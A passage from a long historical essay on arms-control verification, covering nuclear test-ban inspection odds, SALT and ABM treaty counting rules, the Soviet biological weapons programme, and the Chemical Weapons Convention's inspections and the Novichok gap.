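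If instruments recorded 100 ambiguous events a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 3 per cent chance of visiting the test site with three inspections a year and a 7 per cent chance with seven. If the state tested once a year for ten years, the chance of inspectors visiting at least one test site would be 26 per cent (1 − 0.97¹⁰) with three inspections a year and 52 per cent (1 − 0.93¹⁰) with seven.

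| Ambiguous events a year | Inspections a year | Chance of visiting a single test | Chance of visiting at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 26% |
| 100 | 7 | 7% | 52% |
| 15 | 3 | 20% | 89% |
| 15 | 7 | 47% | Over 99% |

The lower half of the table uses a figure from 1962. By then American research had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer shallow earthquakes than seismologists had thought, and that only 10 to 15 events a year above magnitude 4.75 would go unidentified there. Three inspections among 15 events are more likely to reach a secret test than seven among 100, so better seismology helped more than the four extra inspections would have.

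Real inspectors would also have done better than chance because they could have used other evidence to choose sites. They could have ignored events that were too deep for any drill or far out at sea. The Americans planned to concentrate on a part of Siberia that has few natural earthquakes, where any tremor would look suspicious. Satellite photographs, which the United States had from August 1960, might have shown a road or drilling rig near the site of a tremor. A country trying to avoid suspicion could have tested in an earthquake zone instead, but it would have had to bring a large drilling operation to a place with no other reason for one.

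Even inspectors who reached the right area might not find the test. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton bomb in New Mexico and treated the records as if they had come from abroad. The estimated position was so far off that the explosion lay outside the 200 square kilometres that Soviet proposals would have opened to inspectors. The estimated depth was 130 kilometres, when the actual depth was about 350 metres, so the explosion would have been classed as an earthquake.

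A government cannot determine from a calculation of this kind whether a 26 per cent chance is enough. In *Proving the Negative*, an essay that draws lessons from the episode for agreements on AI, Daley (2026) stresses that the three and the seven were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not numbers produced by seismologists. He takes the general argument from Nancy Gallagher, a historian of the politics of nuclear verification, who argues that evidence about detection limits and false alarms narrows the range of reasonable answers, but that politicians decide what counts as "adequate" verification within that range.

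The debate over decoupling shows how this happened. Opponents of a ban assumed the geology that would most help a cheat, and treated any remaining chance of cheating as reason enough to reject a ban. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides were arguing from real physics, but American officials were not always careful with the science. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built the bombs, first announced that no instrument more than about 400 kilometres away had detected the 1957 underground test. After scientists protested, it changed the distance to 3,700 kilometres.

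### What follows detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist at RAND, thought the argument over instruments missed half of the problem. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a state only if it expects the consequences to outweigh what it gains by cheating. He made the point to a wider audience in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". The test ban was almost his only example, according to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001).

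Iklé doubted that world opinion would punish a violator for long, because people forget, and he expected the injured government to have other interests it did not want to risk. He divided military responses into two kinds. A *restorative* response returns both sides to where they would have been without the treaty, for example by resuming tests. A *punitive* response goes further, with more military spending and an end to negotiated restraint. Iklé described the cheat's view of a restorative response as "heads you lose, tails we're even," so the prospect of one deters poorly.

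The inspection figures illustrate his point. Suppose a series of secret tests is worth G to the cheat if nobody finds out. If the only response to discovery is restorative, the cheat gains either G or nothing, so he never loses by cheating, however good the inspections are. If discovery brings a punishment that inflicts a loss of L, he loses on average once L is greater than G × (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of discovery. The loss must therefore be almost as large as the gain if p is 52 per cent, and nearly three times as large if p is 26 per cent. This treats every inspection of a test as a discovery, which is generous to the inspectors.

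Later in 1961 the Soviet Union openly broke an informal pause in testing that the three nuclear powers had observed since November 1958. It resumed testing on 1 September and by the end of the year had carried out 58 tests in the atmosphere, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It had clearly prepared the series during the pause. The United States had not even allowed its weapons laboratories to buy cable, in case this looked like preparation. It conducted a small underground test within two weeks of the Soviet resumption but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. A panel led by Bethe concluded that the Soviet Union had made considerable progress in making its warheads lighter and more powerful. Although no treaty prohibited the Soviet tests, they were a case of full breakout, which better seismometers would not have prevented.

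### Where the tests went after 1963

In July 1963 British, American and Soviet negotiators in Moscow gave up on banning underground tests and finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, as well as any other nuclear explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. The treaty has five short articles and no verification provisions. Each party relied on its own aircraft, satellites and instruments, which everyone considered good enough to detect the tests the treaty covered.

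The table shows the combined tests of the three original parties, using figures from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*. The first column includes a few underwater tests.

| Year | In the atmosphere | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 50 | 5 |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 58 | 11 |
| 1962 | 117 | 60 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 |
| 1964 | 0 | 56 |
| 1965 | 0 | 53 |
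| 1966 | 0 | 66 |
| 1967 | 0 | 59 |
| 1968 | 0 | 73 |

The three countries happened to carry out the same number of tests, 474, in the eight years before 1963 and the eight years after it. The number conducted underground rose from 92 to all 474. The earlier period includes the pause of 1958 to 1961, so the treaty may have slowed testing somewhat compared with the years when all three were testing freely, but it did not come close to stopping it.

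The move underground affected the two rivals differently. The American total rose from 251 tests to 338, while the Soviet total fell from 203 to 133. The United States already had years of practice; it conducted 57 underground tests in 1962, while the Soviet Union conducted one. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, had told the Senate to expect this. He argued that the treaty could increase American superiority because the United States was better at testing underground (Cameron, 2020, *What History Can Teach*).

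The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the treaty only after Kennedy promised an extensive programme of underground tests, well-funded laboratories and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere. Underground tests were a good substitute for most purposes, but engineers could not use them to test the very largest bombs or to study all of a bomb's effects in the air. American strategy was moving away from very large warheads anyway.

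The treaty reduced fallout, which was what many of its supporters had wanted most, although France and China refused to sign and carried out another 69 tests in the atmosphere. The last was a Chinese test in 1980. The treaty did very little to limit American and Soviet weapons development, but it may have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, agrees that it did little to limit the superpowers but thinks it made testing much more expensive for newcomers.

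In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, which again raised the problem of converting seismic magnitude into yield. A lawful 150-kiloton explosion at the main Soviet site would register about magnitude 6.1, but the formula used for Nevada tests would convert that magnitude to about 470 kilotons. In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists replied that the American estimates did not allow enough for the difference in rock between the two sites.

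### Launchers and satellites

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles fast enough to overtake the United States in number. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969, and negotiators on both sides looked for limits that they could check without entering the other country, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* explains. They chose to limit launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines, whereas a missile could be stored in any warehouse. Silos are large concrete structures that take many months to build and never move, and submarines come out of a few known shipyards.

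The Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. It capped submarine launchers at 656 and 740, though the two countries could go up to 710 and 950 by dismantling older launchers. The parties promised to verify compliance by "national technical means", a term that covered spy satellites without naming them. The American government did not publicly admit to having such satellites until 1978. Under Article V, which NTI's *SALT 1* reproduces, each side also agreed not to interfere with the other's means of verification, which ruled out blinding a satellite, for example. Another clause banned deliberate concealment, such as putting a roof over a row of silos.

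The Soviet government, which had turned down seven inspections a year, agreed in writing for the first time not to obstruct American satellites photographing its missile fields. The satellites were already overhead, and they could not see inside buildings.

They also could not look inside a missile, and Article IV of the agreement allowed both sides to modernize and replace the missiles in their silos. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). By 1979 the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles. It then had 1,710 missile launchers, the same number as in 1972, and they carried roughly 7,300 warheads. The table compares launchers with rounded American estimates of all long-range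 warheads, including those on bombers.

| | United States, 1972 | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1972 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 | 2,358 | 2,348 |
| Long-range warheads and bombs | 5,700 | 9,200 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

The Soviet launcher figure for 1972 is the ceiling before any trades. Total stockpiles, which include short-range weapons, followed a different trend. According to *Historical nuclear weapons stockpiles and nuclear tests by country*, the Soviet total grew from about 11,600 in 1970 to 30,100 in 1980, while the American total fell from 26,000 to 23,400.

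American engineers had developed the first multiple warheads in the 1960s, before the agreement, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. But once the agreement stopped the number of launchers from growing, adding warheads was an obvious and cheap way to expand a missile force. Negotiators had discussed a ban on multiple warheads in 1970. The American proposal included on-site inspection, which the Soviet side would not accept. The Soviet proposal would have banned production, which the Americans could not check, but allowed flight tests, which the Soviet Union still needed and the United States had largely finished. Neither government tried very hard to reach a compromise.

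The Nixon administration went ahead with a new land-based missile, a new submarine missile and the B-1 bomber. Cameron explains that the Pentagon and conservative senators wanted these programmes in return for supporting the agreement, and that the administration hoped to reassure allies who worried about Soviet numbers. Cameron also repeats Maurer's interpretation that Nixon was moving the competition from numbers to technology, where the United States had the advantage.

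The Soviet Union also took advantage of the agreement's wording. The agreement prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones and enlarging silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent, but the parties had not agreed on what made a missile heavy. The United States issued its own definition, which the Soviet Union did not accept. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which could carry more than three times the payload. The SS-11 carried a single warhead or a cluster that could not be aimed separately, while the SS-19 could carry six separately aimed warheads. American critics called this cheating, but it was closer to circumvention.

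Satellites detected new construction quite well. In 1973 the United States saw extra silos of an unusual design and raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, a private forum that it and the Soviet Union had set up for such questions. The Soviets replied that the silos were underground command posts. The American government accepted this explanation after watching the sites for several years, but the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical account from a conservative institute, still lists them among the alleged breaches.

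### What SALT II added

Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, a ceiling due to fall later to 2,250. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a second ceiling of 1,320 covered systems with multiple warheads. Bombers with long-range cruise missiles also counted towards this ceiling. Satellites could not see whether a missile carried multiple warheads, so negotiators used counting rules to limit them.

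If a country had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Every launcher that had held such a missile, or was of a type built for one, also counted. Some silos near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in Ukraine held single-warhead missiles but looked the same as nearby silos that held the SS-19. The Soviet Union agreed to count them all under the lower ceiling.

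The treaty also froze the number of warheads on each existing missile type at the highest number its owner had tested. American radars could count the objects that a Soviet missile released in flight, so both sides knew that the limit was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. The American Minuteman III was counted as carrying seven warheads because the United States had once tested it with that many, though it carried three. Such a rule tends to overstate how many warheads a country has. But it also makes violations easier to detect, because engineers would be unlikely to trust a missile with extra warheads without a flight test, which the other side could observe.

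Flight tests therefore became the main evidence. During a test, a missile radios measurements, called telemetry, to its engineers, and foreign listeners can use them to work out its weight, fuel use and payload. SALT II allowed each side only one new type of light land-based missile. A modified missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or payload changed by more than five per cent, and launch weight and payload are hard to measure without telemetry. The treaty banned encrypting telemetry only where this would impede verification. Since listeners could not know what was in an encrypted message, the two sides argued for years about when the ban applied. The revolution in Iran had just closed two American listening posts that followed Soviet missile tests, which gave the treaty's opponents in the Senate another reason to worry.

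In Article XII, each party undertook not to circumvent the treaty through other states or in any other manner. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) already lists an article on non-circumvention. The Soviet negotiators mostly wanted to stop the United States from passing cruise missiles to its allies. They had asked for a ban on such transfers but got this general clause instead. The American government told its allies that the clause added nothing to the ordinary duty to keep a treaty in good faith and would not affect their existing cooperation.

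The clause did not define circumvention, and no instrument could detect it. The clause also had no effect on weapons that the treaty plainly left out. The text, reproduced in *1979 SALT II* (1979), defines an intercontinental missile as one with a range above 5,500 kilometres. From 1976 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a truck-launched missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometres, which could hit all of western Europe. Soviet engineers had built it from two of the three stages of the SS-16, an intercontinental missile that SALT II banned. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering talks, which eventually led to the INF Treaty.

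The Senate never voted on SALT II. Carter asked it to delay the vote in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both governments said they would respect the limits and largely did so until Reagan abandoned them in 1986. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists his complaints, which included encrypted telemetry and the SS-25, which he considered a second new type of missile. The Soviet government said the SS-25 was a modernized version of an older missile, and the encryption made this claim harder to check.

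### The ABM Treaty and the radar at Krasnoyarsk

Nixon and Brezhnev signed a second agreement in May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which was much harder to get round. It prohibited any defence of the whole national territory against long-range missiles. Each country could keep two sites with 100 interceptors each, which a 1974 protocol reduced to one site. The treaty also banned defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. According to a State Department summary, neither party could give air-defence missiles an anti-missile role or build other components to do the work of ABM launchers, interceptors or radars.

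The treaty left both countries few useful ways to redirect the effort it restricted, and the limit held for 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The United States shut down its only site in 1976, within months of completing it, and the Soviet Union kept about 100 interceptors around Moscow. The limit held partly because missile defences in the 1970s were expensive and did not work well, so neither government was giving up much. The treaty also removed one of the main reasons for multiple warheads, but both countries went on deploying them.

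The Soviet Union did breach the ABM Treaty, by building a radar too large to hide. A large radar takes years to build and can guide interceptors as well as give warning of an attack. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a radar the size of a large office building near Krasnoyarsk in central Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites. In 1987 it let a group of American congressmen look around the unfinished building, and in October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. The Soviet Union then demolished it.

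Detection was slow, since the radar had been under construction for several years when the satellite found it. It was still early enough, because the radar never operated and one radar could not have defended the country. Soviet planners had apparently chosen the site to avoid the expense of building on the Arctic coast, not to begin a national defence. The American government protested for six years but did not leave the treaty or build a defence in reply, roughly as Iklé had predicted. The Soviet government gave way when it wanted better relations and new agreements.

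### How far detection improved

Seismologists found a much better way to identify underground explosions at almost the same time as negotiators dropped underground tests from the 1963 treaty. Earthquakes send strong, slow waves along the earth's surface, while explosions send only weak ones. In 1963 James Brune and colleagues compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions and found that most of the earthquakes made surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than those of any explosion of similar strength. Analysts could now compare surface waves with the waves that travel through the earth, instead of relying on the direction of the first movement, which had proved very unreliable. Later research found that, for events of magnitude 4.5 or more, depth and position at sea ruled out 90 per cent as explosions, and comparing the waves identified all the rest. Richards and Zavales conclude that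 by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the standard the United States had demanded in 1963, without the Geneva network or inspectors.

Governments did not pursue a complete ban again for another generation, apart from a brief attempt in the late 1970s. But from 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts, made up of seismologists from both blocs and from neutral countries, met in Geneva to design and try out a monitoring system for such a ban. Daley notes that the group's work took two decades and contributed to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

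The 1996 treaty's seismic network has 170 stations, the same number as one version of the 1958 design. Fifty primary stations send data continuously to an international centre, and the other 120 supply recordings on request. Other stations detect sound in the air and the oceans or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Richards and Zavales put the seismic detection threshold in Eurasia and North America at about magnitude 3.25. This corresponds to an explosion of 25 to 150 tons of TNT in solid rock, if the formulas for Nevada and the main Soviet test site hold for such small explosions. Penney designed his network for explosions of 5,000 tons.

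Ten nuclear tests have taken place since the treaty opened for signature, according to the United Nations, and six of them were North Korean. The network detected all six, including the first, in 2006, which yielded less than a kiloton. Better detection has not ended the dispute over what counts as adequate verification. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, after a debate in which opponents again argued that a state could hide small tests or muffle larger ones. The treaty provides for on-site inspections, but no one can request one until it enters into force. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists nine states whose ratification is still needed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

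The Tally also describes a dispute that shows how small an explosion seismologists can now rule out. Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish scientist, concluded from traces of xenon and barium in the air that North Korea had conducted two very small tests in April and May 2010. Seismologists at Columbia University then examined the records for those weeks and found that no explosion larger than one ton could have taken place, unless a cavity had muffled it.

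## Biological and chemical weapons bans, 1972 to 2026

Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away and satellites can photograph missile silos, but neither helps much with biological weapons, because a factory that makes them can look exactly like one that makes vaccines. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned these weapons without providing for inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on an enormous scale. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors, who have confirmed the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

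### A ban defined by purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but governments could still make and store them. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stocks. His advisers saw little use for these weapons in battle because they act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The advisers also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

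The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members may not make, store or acquire biological agents or toxins (poisons of the kind living things produce) unless the type and amount are justified by medicine, protection or some other peaceful use. Members also may not have any weapons designed to spread these agents or toxins.

The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it bans by purpose instead of listing germs. Under this rule, which specialists call the *general purpose criterion*, everything relevant is prohibited unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Banning the anthrax bacterium outright would have stopped useful work, because anthrax is also a natural disease of cattle and vaccine makers have to grow the bacterium. A list would also have left out whatever biologists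 learned to make next, and the first experiments in genetic engineering were only a year or so away. Richard Guthrie, an analyst who reports from the convention's meetings, points out in CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) that the criterion covers even pathogens nobody has discovered yet. It also has no numerical threshold that a weapons designer could stay just under, as navies could with the 10,000-ton limit on ships.

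Breaches of the Biological Weapons Convention are hard to prove. Inspectors can measure a gun in a shipyard, but if they found a freezer full of anthrax, they would have to work out what it was for. The convention's ban also does not mention research, so they would have to decide where research ended and development began.

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and its early drafts let the United Nations investigate complaints of use. British officials doubted that inspectors could ever verify the ban itself. The Soviet Union opposed foreign inspection, as it had in the test-ban talks. The United States did not insist on it, because it was destroying its weapons anyway and an unverified ban seemed to carry no disadvantage. Under the final text, a member that suspects another of a violation can only consult it or complain to the United Nations Security Council,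 where the Soviet Union had a veto. Russia is the only government that has ever complained to the Council. In October 2022 it claimed that the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine, which Daase and Kuhn (2025), in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, call unfounded. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on the day it opened for signature. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and in the early 1970s its leaders decided to expand the programme and bring in genetic engineering. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biologist, had argued that Soviet biology was falling behind and that military money could help it catch up.

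In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organization for making vaccines and medicines. It made some, but its main job was to develop weapons for the Defence Ministry. Ken Alibek, later its deputy director, said it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites. The army also had its own institutes. The Soviet Union was already violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and it was also preparing for breakout. Its planners relied partly on factories that would start production when war threatened, including a large one at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

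In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from an army institute in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant and said so in March 1980, during the first review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention. They could not prove it, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

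The proof came more than a decade later, when a team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and worked out where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running about four kilometres downwind from the institute, a pattern that bad meat would not have produced. Farm animals had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

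Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described how far the Soviet weapons programme had gone. The British and American governments pressed Gorbachev in private because they had other agreements to conclude with him. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that made little sense for making vaccines, but their hosts blocked some questions and denied any weapons work. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and gave a broader account than Pasechnik's, though researchers have questioned some of his claims.

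Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention, and banned it by decree that April. He also acknowledged that the army had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their sites to one another, starting with non-military ones.

British and American teams visited several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British ones, including Pfizer plants. Russian officials then claimed that a Second World War weapons plant in Indiana, where Pfizer had since made antibiotics, was evidence of a continuing American programme. The three governments could not agree on rules for visiting military sites, and the arrangement had lapsed by about 1996. No Western team has inspected the Russian army's three main biological institutes. Since 2021 the American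 government has said that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

### What the ban changed

The Soviet government disguised much of its weapons work by moving it from the army to Biopreparat, an organization that passed as civilian. This was a violation rather than displacement to a lawful activity, because the convention's broad definition covers weapons work wherever it takes place. But the convention allows any member to work on vaccines, which gave the Soviet government a good excuse to hide behind.

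The ban may even have made cheating more attractive, because once the United States had given up its weapons, a secret programme could provide an advantage that no rival had. Some of those involved also assumed the Americans were cheating. Alibek said he believed this until December 1991, when he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and found them abandoned or converted to other work.

The United States had stopped producing biological weapons before the convention existed, so the treaty did not cause that, but it made Nixon's decision hard for a later president to reverse. Its record elsewhere is mixed. South Africa ran a small programme in the 1980s although it was a member, and Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, built a larger one. Guthrie nevertheless argues in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that biological weapons never became as widespread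 as many commentators feared, and that the convention played a major part in this. The claim is hard to test, because armies had other reasons to dislike these weapons. Still, governments that did pursue them had to do so in secret, so they could not train troops openly or threaten anyone with the weapons.

### Why the inspection protocol failed

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the chairman's draft in July 2001, and the talks stopped. At the end of that year it also tried to terminate the negotiating group's mandate, and this broke up the review conference.

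Drug and biotechnology companies feared that visitors would learn trade secrets. A strain of bacteria or a way of growing it can be worth a lot of money, and a foreign inspector may learn about it without removing anything. Pfizer's experience with the Russian visitors had not reassured the industry.

The American government also had secrets to protect. It ran the world's largest biodefence programme, and an attacker could have learned from a full declaration which diseases it could not yet treat. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small plant from ordinary commercial equipment to see how easily someone could do it. The government said both projects were defensive and therefore lawful, but some arms-control lawyers disagreed about the bomb. Because the ban was defined by purpose,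 an inspector who came across either project would have seen something very like a violation, and would have had to establish what the project was for to judge whether it was one.

Members of the convention also disagreed about export controls. The Australia Group, an informal group of mostly Western countries, coordinates restrictions on sales of dual-use biological and chemical equipment. Iran and several other countries argued that members of the convention should not restrict trade with one another, citing Article X, in which members promise the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes. The United States would not accept a protocol that weakened these controls.

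American officials also doubted that inspectors would catch anyone. Suppose that 2,000 laboratories and factories fall under the rules and two of them secretly make weapons. Inspectors visit 100 sites a year at random, recognize weapons work half the time and wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the innocent sites they visit. They would wrongly suspect about five sites a year and catch a guilty one about once every 20 years.

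Inspectors would do better if they had other evidence. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors in Iraq found that the country had imported far more of one laboratory supply than its hospitals could use, and they kept asking about it. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents, and after a senior official defected the next month, it admitted putting them into weapons. But Iraq had just lost a war, and the inspectors had much wider powers than the protocol offered. Supporters of the protocol argued that even modest inspections would make cheating riskier. Several other governments also had serious objections, so the protocol might have failed even with American support.

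### The talks in 2026

Verification stayed off the agenda until December 2022, when a review conference set up a Working Group to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, says in a United Nations transcript that its main achievement was to break "a 21-year-old deadlock".

The *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the BWC Working Group's chairman circulated that October, recommends that the members set up a further group to work on verification. The Working Group is not drafting an inspection system itself. The new group would study mandatory declarations, on-site and remote methods, and ways to investigate alleged breaches quickly. Its proposals would have to protect national security and intellectual property, so it would face the same problems as in 2001. The draft also encourages governments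 to try out methods with industry and report what they learn, which is similar to how seismologists prepared for the 1996 test-ban treaty.

By February 2026 delegates accepted that the new group should exist, but they disagreed about what it could discuss. The chairman's text referred to "possible legally-binding measures", and some delegations objected to the word "possible" because they thought a verification system could work only if it was binding. The United States wanted verification to cover only Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Others wanted it to cover every article, some of them because including Article X could make a refusal to export equipment a question of compliance.

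At the ninth session, in August, delegates formally agreed on almost all the remaining paragraphs on verification after a Dutch facilitator borrowed wording from Article I, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The convention's secretariat calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the whole text, formally or informally. This figure overstates their progress, because every agreement is provisional until the whole report is adopted by consensus, and one government can block it. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned the language on legally binding measures. Export controls remained deeply contested, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also reports.

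The last session under the group's mandate is on 7 to 11 December, according to the United Nations' *Session Program* (2026). Bencini told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If they agree, the 2027 review conference can set up the verification group, which would normally report to the next review conference, in 2032. Negotiations on an inspection system could therefore begin more than 30 years after the previous talks collapsed. The chairman's draft would increase the convention's secretariat from four staff to seven.

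### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The chemical convention came into force in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, has about 500 staff. It has 193 members, according to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a November 2026 report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

The convention also defines its ban by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, and in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. But negotiators added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and where inspectors go.

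| Chemicals | Main limit or reporting rule | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no use except as weapons | At most one tonne per country, for research, medicine or protection | Regular visits on terms agreed for each site |
| Schedule 2: some commercial uses | Declaration above set amounts | 48 hours' notice, up to four days on site |
| Schedule 3: large commercial uses | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year | Five days' notice, up to one day on site |
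| Most unlisted organic chemicals | Declaration of plants making more than 200 tonnes a year | Five days' notice, up to one day on site |

Inspectors compare a plant's records and equipment with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The company can cover equipment or switch off screens unrelated to the inspection. This arrangement, called *managed access*, helped persuade the chemical industry to support the convention while the drug industry was resisting the biological protocol.

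Before the pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial sites a year out of roughly 5,000 subject to inspection. That averages about one visit per site every 20 years, though inspectors went much more often to plants handling the most dangerous chemicals. The treaty also caps inspections of the two lower categories in the table at 20 a year in any one country, so if a country declares 1,000 such plants, inspectors can visit at most 2 per cent of them a year.

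Inspectors monitored declared chemical weapons much more closely. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes, nearly all of it American or Russian, and inspectors watched the destruction at the plants. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, 11 years after the final deadline. Both fell behind because destroying the weapons safely was slow and expensive, but other members tolerated the delay because inspectors could see the stocks shrinking.

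Inspectors could oversee the destruction only of chemical weapons that governments declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but it kept some and continued to use them. Work there continued after Assad's fall, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports the destruction of another 42 munitions in August 2026.

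The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for *challenge inspections* of undeclared sites. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours. The convention sets no limit on the number of challenge inspections, whereas the test-ban talks had stalled in early 1963 over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

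No country has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although governments have often accused one another of hiding chemical weapons. A country that requests one may reveal how it got its information, and it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The host can delay full access for several days, long enough to clean a laboratory, and can demand an inspection in return. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more any request will look like a hostile act.

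### The Novichok agents

In the 1970s and 1980s, Soviet chemists developed a new group of nerve agents known as Novichok. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed it publicly in 1991 and 1992, while diplomats were finishing the Chemical Weapons Convention. He said the programme's designers had wanted agents whose production could escape the coming controls. Russia prosecuted him for revealing state secrets and later dropped the case.

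The new Novichok agents did not appear on any of the three lists. Western governments knew something about them but did not press to add them, partly because listing them publicly would have shown other countries what to make. Russia declared its 40,000 tonnes of older weapons but did not declare any Novichok.

In March 2018 someone put a Novichok agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal's home in Salisbury, England. Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died in July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

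The attack violated the convention even though the agent was on no list. Under the convention, the lists are for verification and do not define chemical weapons, and murder is not a permitted purpose. The purpose-based ban therefore made it unlawful to develop or keep such a poison as a weapon, as well as to use it. The inspection system had a gap, because the one-tonne ceiling and reporting rules for Schedule 1 did not apply to an unlisted chemical, and a laboratory making a few kilograms of it was far below the 200-tonne threshold. In routine inspections, the OPCW's instruments could also have missed an agent outside their library of relevant chemicals, because they are set up to ignore all others to protect trade secrets.

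In November 2019 the members added four entries to Schedule 1, two proposed by the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and two by Russia. The entries cover Novichok agents and another group of nerve agents, and were the first changes to the lists. Once they took effect in June 2020, governments had to declare any production of these agents, keep it within the one-tonne ceiling and open the site to inspectors.

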